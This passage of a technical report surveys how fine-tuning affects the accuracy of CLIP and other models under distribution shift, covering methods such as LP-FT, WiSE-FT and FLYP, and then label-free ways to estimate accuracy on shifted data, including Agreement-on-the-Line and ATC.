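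CLIP does not necessarily depend on misleading cues more than other models do. *From What to How* (2025) searched several sizes of CLIP for features that contributed unexpectedly strongly to confident ImageNet predictions, and found over 220 cases of failure. CLIP was better than linear classifiers at separating images of a class from images that merely contained a cue associated with it. It was much worse when a class name had two meanings, as "crane" does, or when writing appeared in the picture. Larger CLIP models did better on these tests, and more detailed prompts also helped, particularly against writing. Such weaknesses follow from learning through captions, and a test set such as ImageNetV2 would not necessarily expose them.

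The gains also depend on the type of shift. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) compared zero-shot CLIP with standard ImageNet models and found that CLIP had higher effective robustness on all seven natural shifts tested. On the rest of the benchmark, it generally did no better.

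## What fine-tuning does to accuracy under shift

Zero-shot CLIP does unusually well on shifted images, but people with labelled images for their own task usually fine-tune the model on them. Fine-tuning raises accuracy on the ordinary test and often lowers it on shifted ones. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) measured both effects in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*. The table gives the accuracies they reported, in percent, for ViT-B/16, a mid-sized CLIP model.

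| Test set | Zero-shot | Linear probe | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.3 | 79.9 | 81.3 |
| ImageNetV2 | 61.9 | 69.8 | 70.9 |
| ImageNet-R | 77.6 | 70.8 | 65.6 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.2 | 46.9 | 46.3 |
| ObjectNet | 53.0 | 52.1 | 49.6 |
| ImageNet-A | 49.8 | 46.4 | 36.7 |
| Average of the five shifts | 58.1 | 57.2 | 53.8 |

Full fine-tuning has the highest accuracy on ImageNet but the lowest average on the shifted sets. Even on ImageNetV2, where it raised CLIP's accuracy by 9 points, it removed most of the model's effective robustness. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted predicts 55.6% for the zero-shot model and 70.0% for the fine-tuned one, so CLIP's margin over the prediction fell from 6.3 points to 0.9. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) reports the same decline in models pretrained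 on large datasets, which showed effective robustness during fine-tuning but had lost it by the end.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, also affects accuracy under shift. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned the model twice, each time for ten passes through the data, with learning rates that differed by a factor of ten. ImageNet accuracy differed by 0.3 points between the two runs, but accuracy under shift differed by as much as 8 points. Tuning the learning rate on ImageNet can therefore make a model less robust without noticeably changing its ImageNet score.

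Fine-tuning on more SQuAD questions also reduced robustness in question answering, and *FRAMES-VQA* (2025) extends the comparison of fine-tuning methods to questions about images.

### How fine-tuning distorts features

An image classifier consists of a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a final linear layer, or head, which turns those numbers into class scores. Fine-tuning usually starts with a pretrained extractor and a new head with random weights, and trains both at once. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) argue that training them together causes the loss of accuracy under distribution shift.

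A model with two inputs is enough to show how. Suppose the correct output is 2(x₁ + x₂), and the model predicts

v × (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

where b₁ and b₂ are the feature extractor and v is the head. Pretraining has found the ideal features, b₁ = b₂ = 1, so only v is missing, and its correct value is 2. In all the training examples, x₂ happens to be 0. Fine-tuning from v = 0 then goes as follows:

1. The gradient for b₂ is proportional to x₂, which is always 0 in training, so b₂ stays at 1.
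2. The predictions are too small, so training increases both v and b₁.
3. Training stops when v × b₁ = 2, because every training example is then correct. With very small steps, v² − b₁² keeps its initial value of −1, which gives b₁ ≈ 1.60 and v ≈ 1.25.
4. A shifted example has x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. The correct output is 2, but the model predicts 1.25 × 1 = 1.25.

Fine-tuning fits the head to a feature that changed during training, which leaves it wrong for the unchanged feature. A linear probe would have kept b₁ and b₂ at 1 and found v = 2, which is correct for every input. Stopping fine-tuning early does not help, because v rises from 0 to 1.25 and never reaches 2.

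Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this for networks with two linear layers. If the pretrained features are nearly perfect and the shifted data vary in directions absent from the training data, a fine-tuned model has a higher OOD error than a linear probe throughout training. On ID data, the fine-tuned model has the lower error when the features are imperfect, because fine-tuning can correct them and a linear probe can't.

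The example also suggests training the head first as a remedy. If fine-tuning starts from v = 2, the training error is already zero, so the features don't change. Kumar and colleagues call this method LP-FT, for linear probing then fine-tuning.

### Linear probing first

They compared the three procedures on ten shifts, using CLIP for ImageNet and several pretrained ResNet-50s for the rest. Some of these shifts have not appeared earlier in this report. STL is a set of small photographs with nearly the same classes as CIFAR-10. Living-17 and Entity-30 test on new subtypes of a class, such as polar bears after training on black bears. In DomainNet, the model trains on sketches and is tested on photographs, paintings and clip art. In this version of FMoW, the model trains on images from North America and is tested on images from Africa and Europe.

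| Accuracy (%) | Fine-tuning | Linear probe | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID, average of six datasets | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |
| OOD, average of ten shifts | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
| STL | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| Entity-30 | 60.7 | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| Living-17 | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| DomainNet | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| FMoW | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
| Four ImageNet shifts, average | 48.1 | 58.1 | 60.6 |

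Fine-tuning was about 2 points more accurate than the linear probe on in-distribution data and about 7 points less accurate on out-of-distribution data. LP-FT had the highest average accuracy on both. Kumar and colleagues count it as the best method on all ten shifts, although its average on Entity-30 is 0.9 points below the linear probe's, a difference within the margin of error.

DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A account for most of the linear probe's 7-point lead, with gaps of 18 to 24 points. On DomainNet, fine-tuning was also about 5 points worse on the ID sketches, perhaps because there were only about 20,000 of them, so that result does not show a trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy. Fine-tuning did better than the linear probe on the two rebuilt test sets, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, as the theory implies for small shifts.

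Kumar and colleagues also tested the explanation. Even when they chose the stopping point and learning rate using OOD labels, which a real user would not have, fine-tuning averaged 61.3% against 67.1% for linear probing. When they replaced the pretrained network for Living-17 with a weaker one, fine-tuning was more accurate on the shifted images too, at 71% against 66%.

The direct measurement of distortion in "Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution" is less convincing. On Living-17, fine-tuning moved the features of ID images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of OOD images by 0.0167. The difference is in the predicted direction, but it is much smaller than in the two-input example, where the second feature did not move at all. Real networks share most of their weights between familiar and unfamiliar images, so the linear model describes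 them only loosely. LP-FT moved both kinds of features about 20 times less than fine-tuning did.

A randomly initialized head can't fully explain why fine-tuning lowers accuracy under shift. Wortsman and colleagues started fine-tuning from CLIP's zero-shot head, which is built from the class names, and accuracy still fell on four of their five shifted sets. But a trained linear probe scores over 11 points higher on ImageNet than the zero-shot head, so fine-tuning can still lower the loss by changing the features.

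### Averaging the weights

Wortsman and colleagues' own remedy, WiSE-FT, leaves the training alone and changes the model afterwards. It takes a weighted average of every weight in the zero-shot model and the corresponding weight in the fine-tuned one:

θ = (1 − α) × θ_zero-shot + α × θ_fine-tuned

Setting α = 0 gives the zero-shot model, and α = 1 gives the fine-tuned one. The result is a single network, so it takes no extra compute to run. The table lists accuracies in percent for ViT-B/16 and for ViT-L/14, a larger CLIP model; "shifts" is the average over the same five sets as before.

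| α | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | ViT-B/16, shifts | ViT-L/14, ImageNet | ViT-L/14, shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.3 | 58.1 | 76.6 | 73.3 |
| 0.25 | 77.8 | 63.0 | 84.2 | 77.1 |
| 0.4 | 80.5 | 63.5 | 86.2 | 77.3 |
| 0.5 | 81.7 | 63.0 | 86.8 | 76.9 |
| 0.7 | 82.6 | 60.6 | 87.1 | 74.9 |
| 1 | 81.3 | 53.8 | 86.2 | 68.6 |

Over much of the range of α, the averaged model beats both of the networks it combines, so α does not simply trade one accuracy for the other. With ViT-B/16 and α = 0.5, the averaged model is 9 points better than the fine-tuned model under shift and slightly better on ImageNet. Finding the best α for a particular shift requires labelled shifted images. Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5 as a default, which came within half a point of the best average accuracy under shift for both models.

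Averaging the weights of two networks trained from different random starting points normally produces a network that does no better than guessing. Here the fine-tuned weights began as the zero-shot weights, and accuracy stays high everywhere on the line between the two. Wortsman and colleagues relate this to earlier findings about networks that share part of their training, but they do not explain why accuracy on shifted data also stays high.

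Averaging the weights is easier to understand when only the head is trained, because it is then the same as averaging the two models' class scores. Suppose that, for a sketch of a dog, the zero-shot model gives "dog" 5 and "wolf" 2, while the fine-tuned model gives "dog" 3 and "wolf" 4. The averages are 4 for "dog" and 3 for "wolf", so the combined model correctly answers "dog", because the zero-shot model's first choice had a larger lead over its second. In the experiments, the zero-shot model tended to have the larger lead on shifted images, and the fine-tuned model had the larger lead on ImageNet.

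Wortsman and colleagues report that averaging the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights improves accuracy over the fine-tuned model by 2 to 23 points on six further shifts. The 23-point gain comes from a test on neighbouring video frames, where fine-tuning had cut accuracy from 95.8% to 66.5%. Averaging brought it back to 89.7%, still 6 points below the zero-shot model. A much stronger model, BASIC-L, showed the same pattern on the ImageNet shifts. Its mean accuracy was 84.1% zero-shot, 76.3% after fine-tuning and 83.4% with α = 0.5. A model that is already very accurate zero-shot has less to gain from fine-tuning.

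### Keeping the pretraining loss

Ordinary fine-tuning replaces CLIP's contrastive loss with a classification loss. In *Finetune like you pretrain*, Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022) keep the contrastive loss. Their method, FLYP, turns each label into a caption such as "a photo of a payphone" and continues to train CLIP to match images with captions, updating both the image and text encoders. They tested it with ViT-B/16. The ImageNet OOD column is the average of the five shifts, the iWildCam scores are macro F1, and the FMoW OOD score is accuracy in the worst region.

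| Method | ImageNet ID | ImageNet OOD | iWildCam ID | iWildCam OOD | FMoW ID | FMoW OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 58.7 | 8.7 | 11.0 | 20.4 | 18.7 |
| Linear probe | 79.9 | 57.2 | 44.5 | 31.1 | 48.2 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 81.4 | 54.8 | 48.1 | 35.0 | 68.5 | 39.2 |
| LP-FT | 81.8 | 60.5 | 49.7 | 34.7 | 68.4 | 40.4 |
| FLYP | 82.6 | 60.2 | 52.2 | 35.6 | 68.6 | 41.3 |

FLYP clearly improves on ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet and its shifts. Its lead over LP-FT is mostly in ID accuracy, and their small OOD differences on iWildCam and FMoW are within the margins of error. Weight averaging helps FLYP more than LP-FT. With α chosen by ID accuracy, FLYP reached 82.9% on ImageNet and 63.2% under shift, compared with 82.1% and 61.8% for LP-FT.

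Goyal and colleagues looked for the cause by changing one part of FLYP at a time. Keeping the text encoder fixed lowered the iWildCam scores by 2.5 points ID and 1.3 OOD. Using a classification loss while still training both encoders lowered them by 2 points ID and 0.6 OOD. Varying the wording of the captions made no difference on ImageNet.

The contrastive loss also has an apparent flaw: when a batch contains two images of the same class, it treats each image's caption as wrong for the other. Correcting this flaw lowered accuracy by 1.3 points on a tumour-detection task. The researchers conclude that what matters is matching the pretraining procedure exactly, but say they can't explain why.

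### When fine-tuning helps under shift

On iWildCam and FMoW, fine-tuning did not cost OOD accuracy. It more than doubled it. Zero-shot CLIP could hardly do either task, probably because web captions rarely name the species in a camera-trap picture or the use of a building seen from above. There was little robustness to lose. Wortsman and colleagues found the same on both datasets:

| | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 |
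|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW, ID accuracy | 28.0 | 73.3 | 73.0 |
| FMoW, OOD worst-region accuracy | 23.8 | 46.0 | 49.5 |
| iWildCam, ID macro F1 | 15.1 | 52.1 | 55.8 |
| iWildCam, OOD macro F1 | 15.5 | 39.9 | 46.1 |

It is odd that averaging with such a poor model would help, and Goyal and colleagues found that it did not improve their fine-tuned baseline on either dataset. They chose α by ID validation score, whereas Wortsman and colleagues fixed it at 0.5, which may explain part of the disagreement.

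The two comparisons of linear probing and fine-tuning on FMoW also disagree. Linear probing was 4.6 points more accurate OOD than fine-tuning in Kumar and colleagues' experiments, but 8.7 points less accurate in Goyal and colleagues'. The two groups used different splits, and Kumar and colleagues used a network pretrained on unlabelled satellite images, while Goyal and colleagues used CLIP. The results fit the theory's condition that linear probing is more accurate OOD only if the pretrained features already suit the task.

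Fine-tuning can also raise accuracy under distribution shifts from ImageNet. ALIGN, a model similar to CLIP, gained 0.4 points on average across the shifts, and a vision transformer pretrained on a Google dataset of 300 million images gained 4.5. Both gained about 12 points on ImageNet itself, so most of the improvement did not carry over to the shifted data.

### Later methods and doubts about the gains

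Most newer methods also try to keep the fine-tuned model close to the pretrained one, but they differ in which of its properties they preserve. *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) tries to preserve the geometry of CLIP's image and text vectors. *StarFT* (2025) builds on FLYP and adds a loss term meant to reduce reliance on misleading cues.

Mixout resets a random selection of weights to their pretrained values at each training step. In *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling*, Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) argue that this limits a model when the pretrained weights suit the task poorly, as on iWildCam. Their version, GMixout, resets weights to a running average of their recent values and changes the selection less often. It did better than Mixout across five benchmarks.

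Progress on the standard test has been slow. *Re-calibrated Contrastive Loss for Transformation-Aware Prompt Conditioning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports in-distribution accuracy of 83.3% and out-of-distribution accuracy 0.9 points above the previous best method. FLYP reached 82.6% on ImageNet in 2022.

Gains of this size are smaller than the effect of choosing α. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* lists WiSE-FT at 81.7% on ImageNet and 78.7% on ImageNet-R, which is Wortsman and colleagues' result for α = 0.5. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) lists it at 82.5% and 75.1%, which is close to their result for α = 0.7. At α = 0.5, WiSE-FT is 3.8 points ahead of FLYP on the average of four shifted sets and 0.9 points behind on ImageNet, but that comparison uses FLYP without weight averaging. A fair test would plot every method's results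 across the full range of α.

The choice of baseline also matters. Kumar and colleagues compared LP-FT with a linear probe on DomainNet, but not with a zero-shot model. In preliminary tests with CLIP, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues fine-tuned on DomainNet's sketches and found that none of the existing robust methods they tried beat the zero-shot model on photographs, paintings and clip art. In that setting, someone who expected mainly shifted images would have done better to use CLIP without fine-tuning.

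Other experiments find no trade-off between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) compared seven fine-tuning strategies on six datasets and found that out-of-distribution robustness closely followed ordinary accuracy. Only robustness to adversarial attacks consistently conflicted with ordinary accuracy.

The effect of fine-tuning on accuracy under shift may depend on the pretraining data. In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on each of eight shifted ImageNet sets in turn, such as ImageNet-R, tested them on the other seven, and averaged the changes in accuracy. A vision transformer pretrained only on ImageNet gained 1.3 points from ordinary fine-tuning, 2.3 from LP-FT and 3.6 from WiSE-FT.

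The result was very different for CLIP models pretrained on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion web images. They were the most robust on most of the sets before fine-tuning, but afterwards less robust than models pretrained on much smaller datasets. Linear probing worked best for these models. Robustness also collapsed in models pretrained on 400 million LAION images, but not in those pretrained on 100 million or on class labels. Hwang and colleagues limit the finding to small fine-tuning sets, and several of theirs have 10,000 images or fewer, compared with ImageNet's 1.28 million.

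## Estimating accuracy under shift without labels

A hospital that installs a tumour classifier has plenty of its own scans but usually few labels for them, and the classifier's published accuracy was measured on scans from other hospitals. To estimate the classifier's accuracy on its own scans, the hospital has only labelled scans from those other hospitals and unlabelled scans of its own.

If the hospital knew the accuracy line for this shift, it could convert the model's ID accuracy into an expected OOD accuracy, but fitting that line requires OOD labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way to estimate the line without those labels.

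### Agreement between models

The agreement between two models is the share of inputs for which they predict the same class, whether or not the prediction is right. Measuring it takes no labels, but agreement alone is a poor guide to accuracy. Two models that are each 80% accurate agree on only 60% of inputs if they never fail on the same one, and on 100% if they make identical mistakes.

Baek and colleagues measured ID and OOD agreement for pairs drawn from hundreds of neural networks and plotted one against the other on the probit scale. The agreements lay close to a line when the networks' accuracies did, and only then. In those cases, the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept.

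| Shifted test set | Accuracy: slope, intercept | R² | Agreement: slope, intercept | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842, −0.216 | 0.999 | 0.857, −0.205 | 0.997 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.946, −0.309 | 0.997 | 0.972, −0.274 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10-C, fog | 0.834, −0.228 | 0.995 | 0.870, −0.239 | 0.996 |
| FMoW | 0.952, −0.163 | 0.998 | 0.954, −0.121 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10.2 (another rebuilt set) | 0.768, −0.287 | 0.999 | 0.839, −0.226 | 0.996 |
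| iWildCam | 0.700, −0.037 | 0.738 | 0.411, −0.094 | 0.424 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.373, 0.046 | 0.263 | 0.381, 0.075 | 0.226 |

Among the straight-line cases in the table, CIFAR-10.2 is the only one where the slopes of the accuracy and agreement lines differ by more than chance would explain. For a network with 90% in-distribution accuracy, the accuracy line gives about 76% on CIFAR-10.2 and the agreement line about 80%.

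The match holds for pairs of networks with different architectures, and even for versions of one network saved at different points in training. But it seems to depend on the kind of model. On foggy CIFAR-10 images, random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers have accuracies on the same line as the networks, but their agreements follow other lines. Baek and colleagues do not know why neural networks behave differently.

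### ALine-S and ALine-D

The simpler of their two estimation methods, ALine-S, works as follows:

1. Collect several networks trained for the same task and run them all on labelled ID validation data and unlabelled OOD data.
2. For every pair of networks, compute the ID agreement and the OOD agreement.
3. Convert the agreements to the probit scale and fit a line through them, which gives a slope a and an intercept b.
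4. Convert each network's ID accuracy to the probit scale, multiply it by a, add b, and convert the result back to a percentage.

Suppose the slope is 0.9 and the intercept is −0.3. An ID accuracy of 90% has a probit value of 1.28. The estimated OOD probit value is 0.9 × 1.28 − 0.3 = 0.85, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 80%.

ALine-S gives the same estimate to any two networks with the same ID accuracy. ALine-D also uses how much each particular pair agrees on the shifted data. Writing z for a probit value, it assumes for every pair that

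average z(OOD accuracy) = z(OOD agreement) + a × (average z(ID accuracy) − z(ID agreement))

Suppose two networks with 90% ID accuracy agree on 88% of ID inputs and 75% of OOD inputs. The right-hand side is 0.67 + 0.9 × (1.28 − 1.17), or about 0.77, which corresponds to an accuracy of 78%. The estimate is lower than 80% because the pair agrees less under the shift than the fitted line predicts. One pair gives one equation with two unknown accuracies, so ALine-D needs at least three networks. With more than three, it finds the accuracies that best fit all the equations.

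ALine-D's estimates were off by an average of 1.1 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 1.3 on FMoW. Using OOD agreement as the estimate gave errors of 6.0 and 9.0 points. Estimating a single network's accuracy doesn't require training dozens of others, because checkpoints from one training run can serve as the collection of models. With checkpoints, the average error was 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2.

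The method also works for question answering if F1, computed by treating one model's answer as correct, replaces the count of identical predictions. For 99 SQuAD models tested on Amazon reviews, ALine-D had an average error of 2.8 points.

### Estimates from confidence

Most competing methods need only one model. A classifier assigns a probability to each class, and the highest of these is its confidence. The crudest estimate of accuracy is average confidence on the new data, which tends to be too high because networks are often overconfident. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021) proposed using the change in average confidence instead. In the version called DOC-Feat, if confidence falls by 6 points between the ID and OOD data, the estimate is the ID accuracy minus 6 points. (The formula printed in *Agreement-on-the-Line* has the opposite sign, apparently by mistake.)

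*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) presents average thresholded confidence (ATC), which estimates accuracy as the share of predictions with confidence above a threshold. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 validation images right. ATC sets the threshold so that 100 of those images, the same number the model got wrong, fall below it, say at a confidence of 0.7. If 220 of 1,000 shifted images fall below 0.7, the estimated accuracy on the shifted images is 78%. The images below the threshold need not be the ones the model gets wrong, as long as the two numbers match. Garg and colleagues also use a version based on entropy, which takes all the class probabilities into account.

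In Baek and colleagues' comparison, ATC came closest to ALine-D in performance. It had a lower average error on ImageNetV2 (1.1 points against 2.1) but was less reliable for networks with low OOD accuracy. ALine-D did better on Camelyon17 (5.5 points against 11.9), even though neither accuracy nor agreement follows a linear trend there. On iWildCam, plain average confidence had a slightly lower error than ALine-D (4.5 points against 5.0).

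### Fine-tuned copies that agree too much

Baek and colleagues mostly used networks trained for a long time on the task itself. Fine-tuned copies of a foundation model share nearly all their training, so they may make the same mistakes. If a shift lowers every copy's accuracy from 90% to 80% but the copies still agree on 97% of inputs, the agreement line stays near the diagonal, and ALine-S predicts almost no loss of accuracy.

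*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compares three ways to make the copies differ: starting the output layer from different random weights, ordering the training data differently, and training each copy on a different random 10% of the data. The researchers trained linear probes on CLIP features for CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned two small language models, GPT-2 Medium and OPT-125M, for text tasks. The table gives the mean absolute percentage error they report for ALine-D. This error is relative to the true score, so an estimate of 55% for a true accuracy of 50% is off by 5 points, which is an error of 10%.

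| What differs between copies | CIFAR-10-C | SQuAD-Shifts, Amazon | SQuAD-Shifts, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial output layer | 14.6 | 6.3 | 3.5 |
| Order of the data | 37.0 | 10.3 | 9.6 |
| Subset of the data | 35.9 | 16.2 | 13.9 |

Random output layers may work best because training cannot change a linear layer's weights in directions along which the training features never vary, though the study does not prove this. Copies that start with different weights keep their differences in those directions, so they disagree when shifted images vary along them. Copies that start with the same weights stay identical there and make the same errors. Any of the three sources of randomness was enough for networks trained from scratch for up to 200 passes through the data.

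A collection can also consist of language models built on different foundation models. The SQuAD and SQuAD-Shifts scores of fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, OPT, Llama 2 and several others fell on a single line, and the models' agreement with one another followed nearly the same line. The researchers suspect that these models' pretraining texts are more alike than the image datasets used to train different vision models.

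They then compared the estimators on larger collections, using CLIP probes for images and fine-tuned GPT, OPT and Llama models for text. The errors are again percentages of the true score.

| Test set | ALine-D | ALine-S | ATC | DOC-Feat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, selected corruptions | 5.44 | 4.73 | 6.90 | 11.91 |
| ImageNet-C, selected corruptions | 15.03 | 14.17 | 15.90 | 13.42 |
| ImageNetV2 | 8.44 | 8.43 | 3.02 | 8.43 |
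| FMoW | 14.26 | 7.29 | 12.17 | 8.76 |
| SQuAD-Shifts, new Wikipedia | 6.33 | 6.58 | 5.18 | 7.50 |
| SQuAD-Shifts, New York Times | 1.64 | 1.75 | 4.01 | 2.80 |
| SQuAD-Shifts, Reddit | 3.61 | 3.48 | 19.06 | 9.18 |
| SQuAD-Shifts, Amazon | 3.61 | 4.93 | 24.35 | 7.31 |

The agreement methods are clearly better on Reddit posts and Amazon reviews, where models lose the most accuracy. Results on images are mixed, though ATC is far better on ImageNetV2.

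The CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C figures exclude every corruption for which agreement had an R² of 0.95 or less, mainly noise and glass blur. On CIFAR-10-C with Gaussian noise, ALine-D's error was 65.6%, compared with 42.8% for ATC. On ImageNet-C with glass blur, it was 74.2%, compared with 16.0% for ATC. ATC had a lower error than ALine-D on all ten excluded corruptions. If the study's CIFAR-10-C average covers 19 equally weighted types, including the four excluded ones raises the average error to about 14% for ALine-D and about 12% for ATC, which reverses their order.

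### Can a user detect failure?

The exclusions are defensible because they can be made without labels. A user can compute the R² of agreement before trusting ALine, and switch to ATC or collect labels if the R² is low. Confidence methods have no comparable check. The study also excluded iWildCam and Camelyon17 based on the R² of agreement.

However, a high R² doesn't guarantee a good estimate. Copies that differed only in the order or subset of their data also had agreements that fell close to a straight line, but its slope was wrong. An agreement line near the diagonal could mean that the shift is harmless or that the copies are too similar, and the unlabelled data alone may not be enough to tell which. The method was also unreliable for foundation models used zero-shot. Among checkpoints of the language model OLMo-7B, F1 on the original data was only weakly correlated with F1 on the shifted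 data, and the same was true of agreement.

No method can avoid this problem entirely. Garg and colleagues prove that unlabelled data determine a classifier's OOD accuracy only if some assumption about the shift also determines how inputs relate to labels. For example, suppose a classifier calls every scan with a shadow "ill". At the old hospital, half the patients are ill, 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones have a shadow, and the classifier is 80% accurate. At the new hospital, 84% of scans have a shadow. There are at least two possible explanations:

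- Illness is more common, at 90% of patients, and looks the same as before. The classifier is then 88% accurate.
- Shadows are more common, but the chance that a patient with a shadow is ill is still 75%, and for a patient without one still 12.5%. The classifier is then 77% accurate.

The unlabelled scans look the same in both cases, so any estimator must give the same estimate for both. Agreement between models also can't reveal a change in the correct answers alone, such as a footballer's move to a new team, because models trained on the old facts may still agree perfectly.

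### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Some newer methods use more of a classifier's output than its confidence. *ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) uses logits, the raw class scores that a network converts to probabilities. It learns from validation data which regions of logit space tend to contain correct predictions, so one class can need a higher score than another for a prediction to be judged likely correct. On a subpopulation shift in the WILDS Amazon reviews, its average error was 1.0 points, compared with 5.9 for ATC. On CIFAR-10-C, ATC did better, with an error of 2.3 points compared with 4.2 for ALSA.

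*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces FRAP, which uses an outside model, CLIP, to estimate accuracy. FRAP blends the tested classifier's predictions with CLIP's, giving more weight to whichever is more confident, and checks how well the classifier matches the blend. Its average error over 18 groups of test sets was 6.5 points, compared with 8.5 for ATC and 6.7 for the best earlier method tested. It came first on only six of the 18, and the comparison did not include ALine. Replacing CLIP's predictions with random ones raised the error only to 8.1 points, still below ATC's, so CLIP's knowledge accounts for only part of the result.

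A user may prefer a cautious upper limit on error to a best guess. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, point out that existing estimates often overstate accuracy under large shifts, when errors matter most. They build on a method that trains a second network, the critic, to agree with the classifier on ID data and disagree with it as much as possible on OOD data. If the classifier's ID error is 10% and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of ID inputs and 25% of OOD inputs, the OOD error should be at most 10 + 25 − 2 = 33%, plus an allowance for sampling. ODD tightens this limit by discouraging disagreement on OOD inputs that resemble the ID data. The limit holds only if the classifier's error rises no more from ID to OOD data than its disagreement with the critic does.

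Choosing between models is easier than estimating their accuracy. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranks six chest X-ray models across three shifts between hospitals. The best rank correlation with true performance was 0.943. With six models and no ties, this means that two adjacent models were in the wrong order.

For chatbots, researchers often use agreement directly, without fitting a line. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), three language models inferred people's ethnicity from their names in eight settings. The models' agreement had a rank correlation of 0.98 with their accuracy, so it was a good guide to which settings were feasible. But language models tend to make the same mistakes. In a regression on results from HELM, a public set of language-model tests,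 *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer roughly 60% of the time, and more often if both were accurate overall. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, found consistent but incorrect answers to financial questions in two families of leading models. No measure based only on agreement can detect such errors. Gorbett (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measures how improbable one model's answer is under a second model, which may expose confident errors if the second model does not share them.

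Labelling a small sample avoids the assumptions that label-free estimates rely on. In *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested three models that return findings without a confidence score. They used a small number of local labels to estimate how often each model agreed with a hospital's reference labels, and concluded that this agreement has to be measured again for every site and every way of asking the question. With 400 randomly chosen and correctly labelled examples, the margin of error for a model that is 80% accurate is about 4 percentage points either way, whatever the shift.
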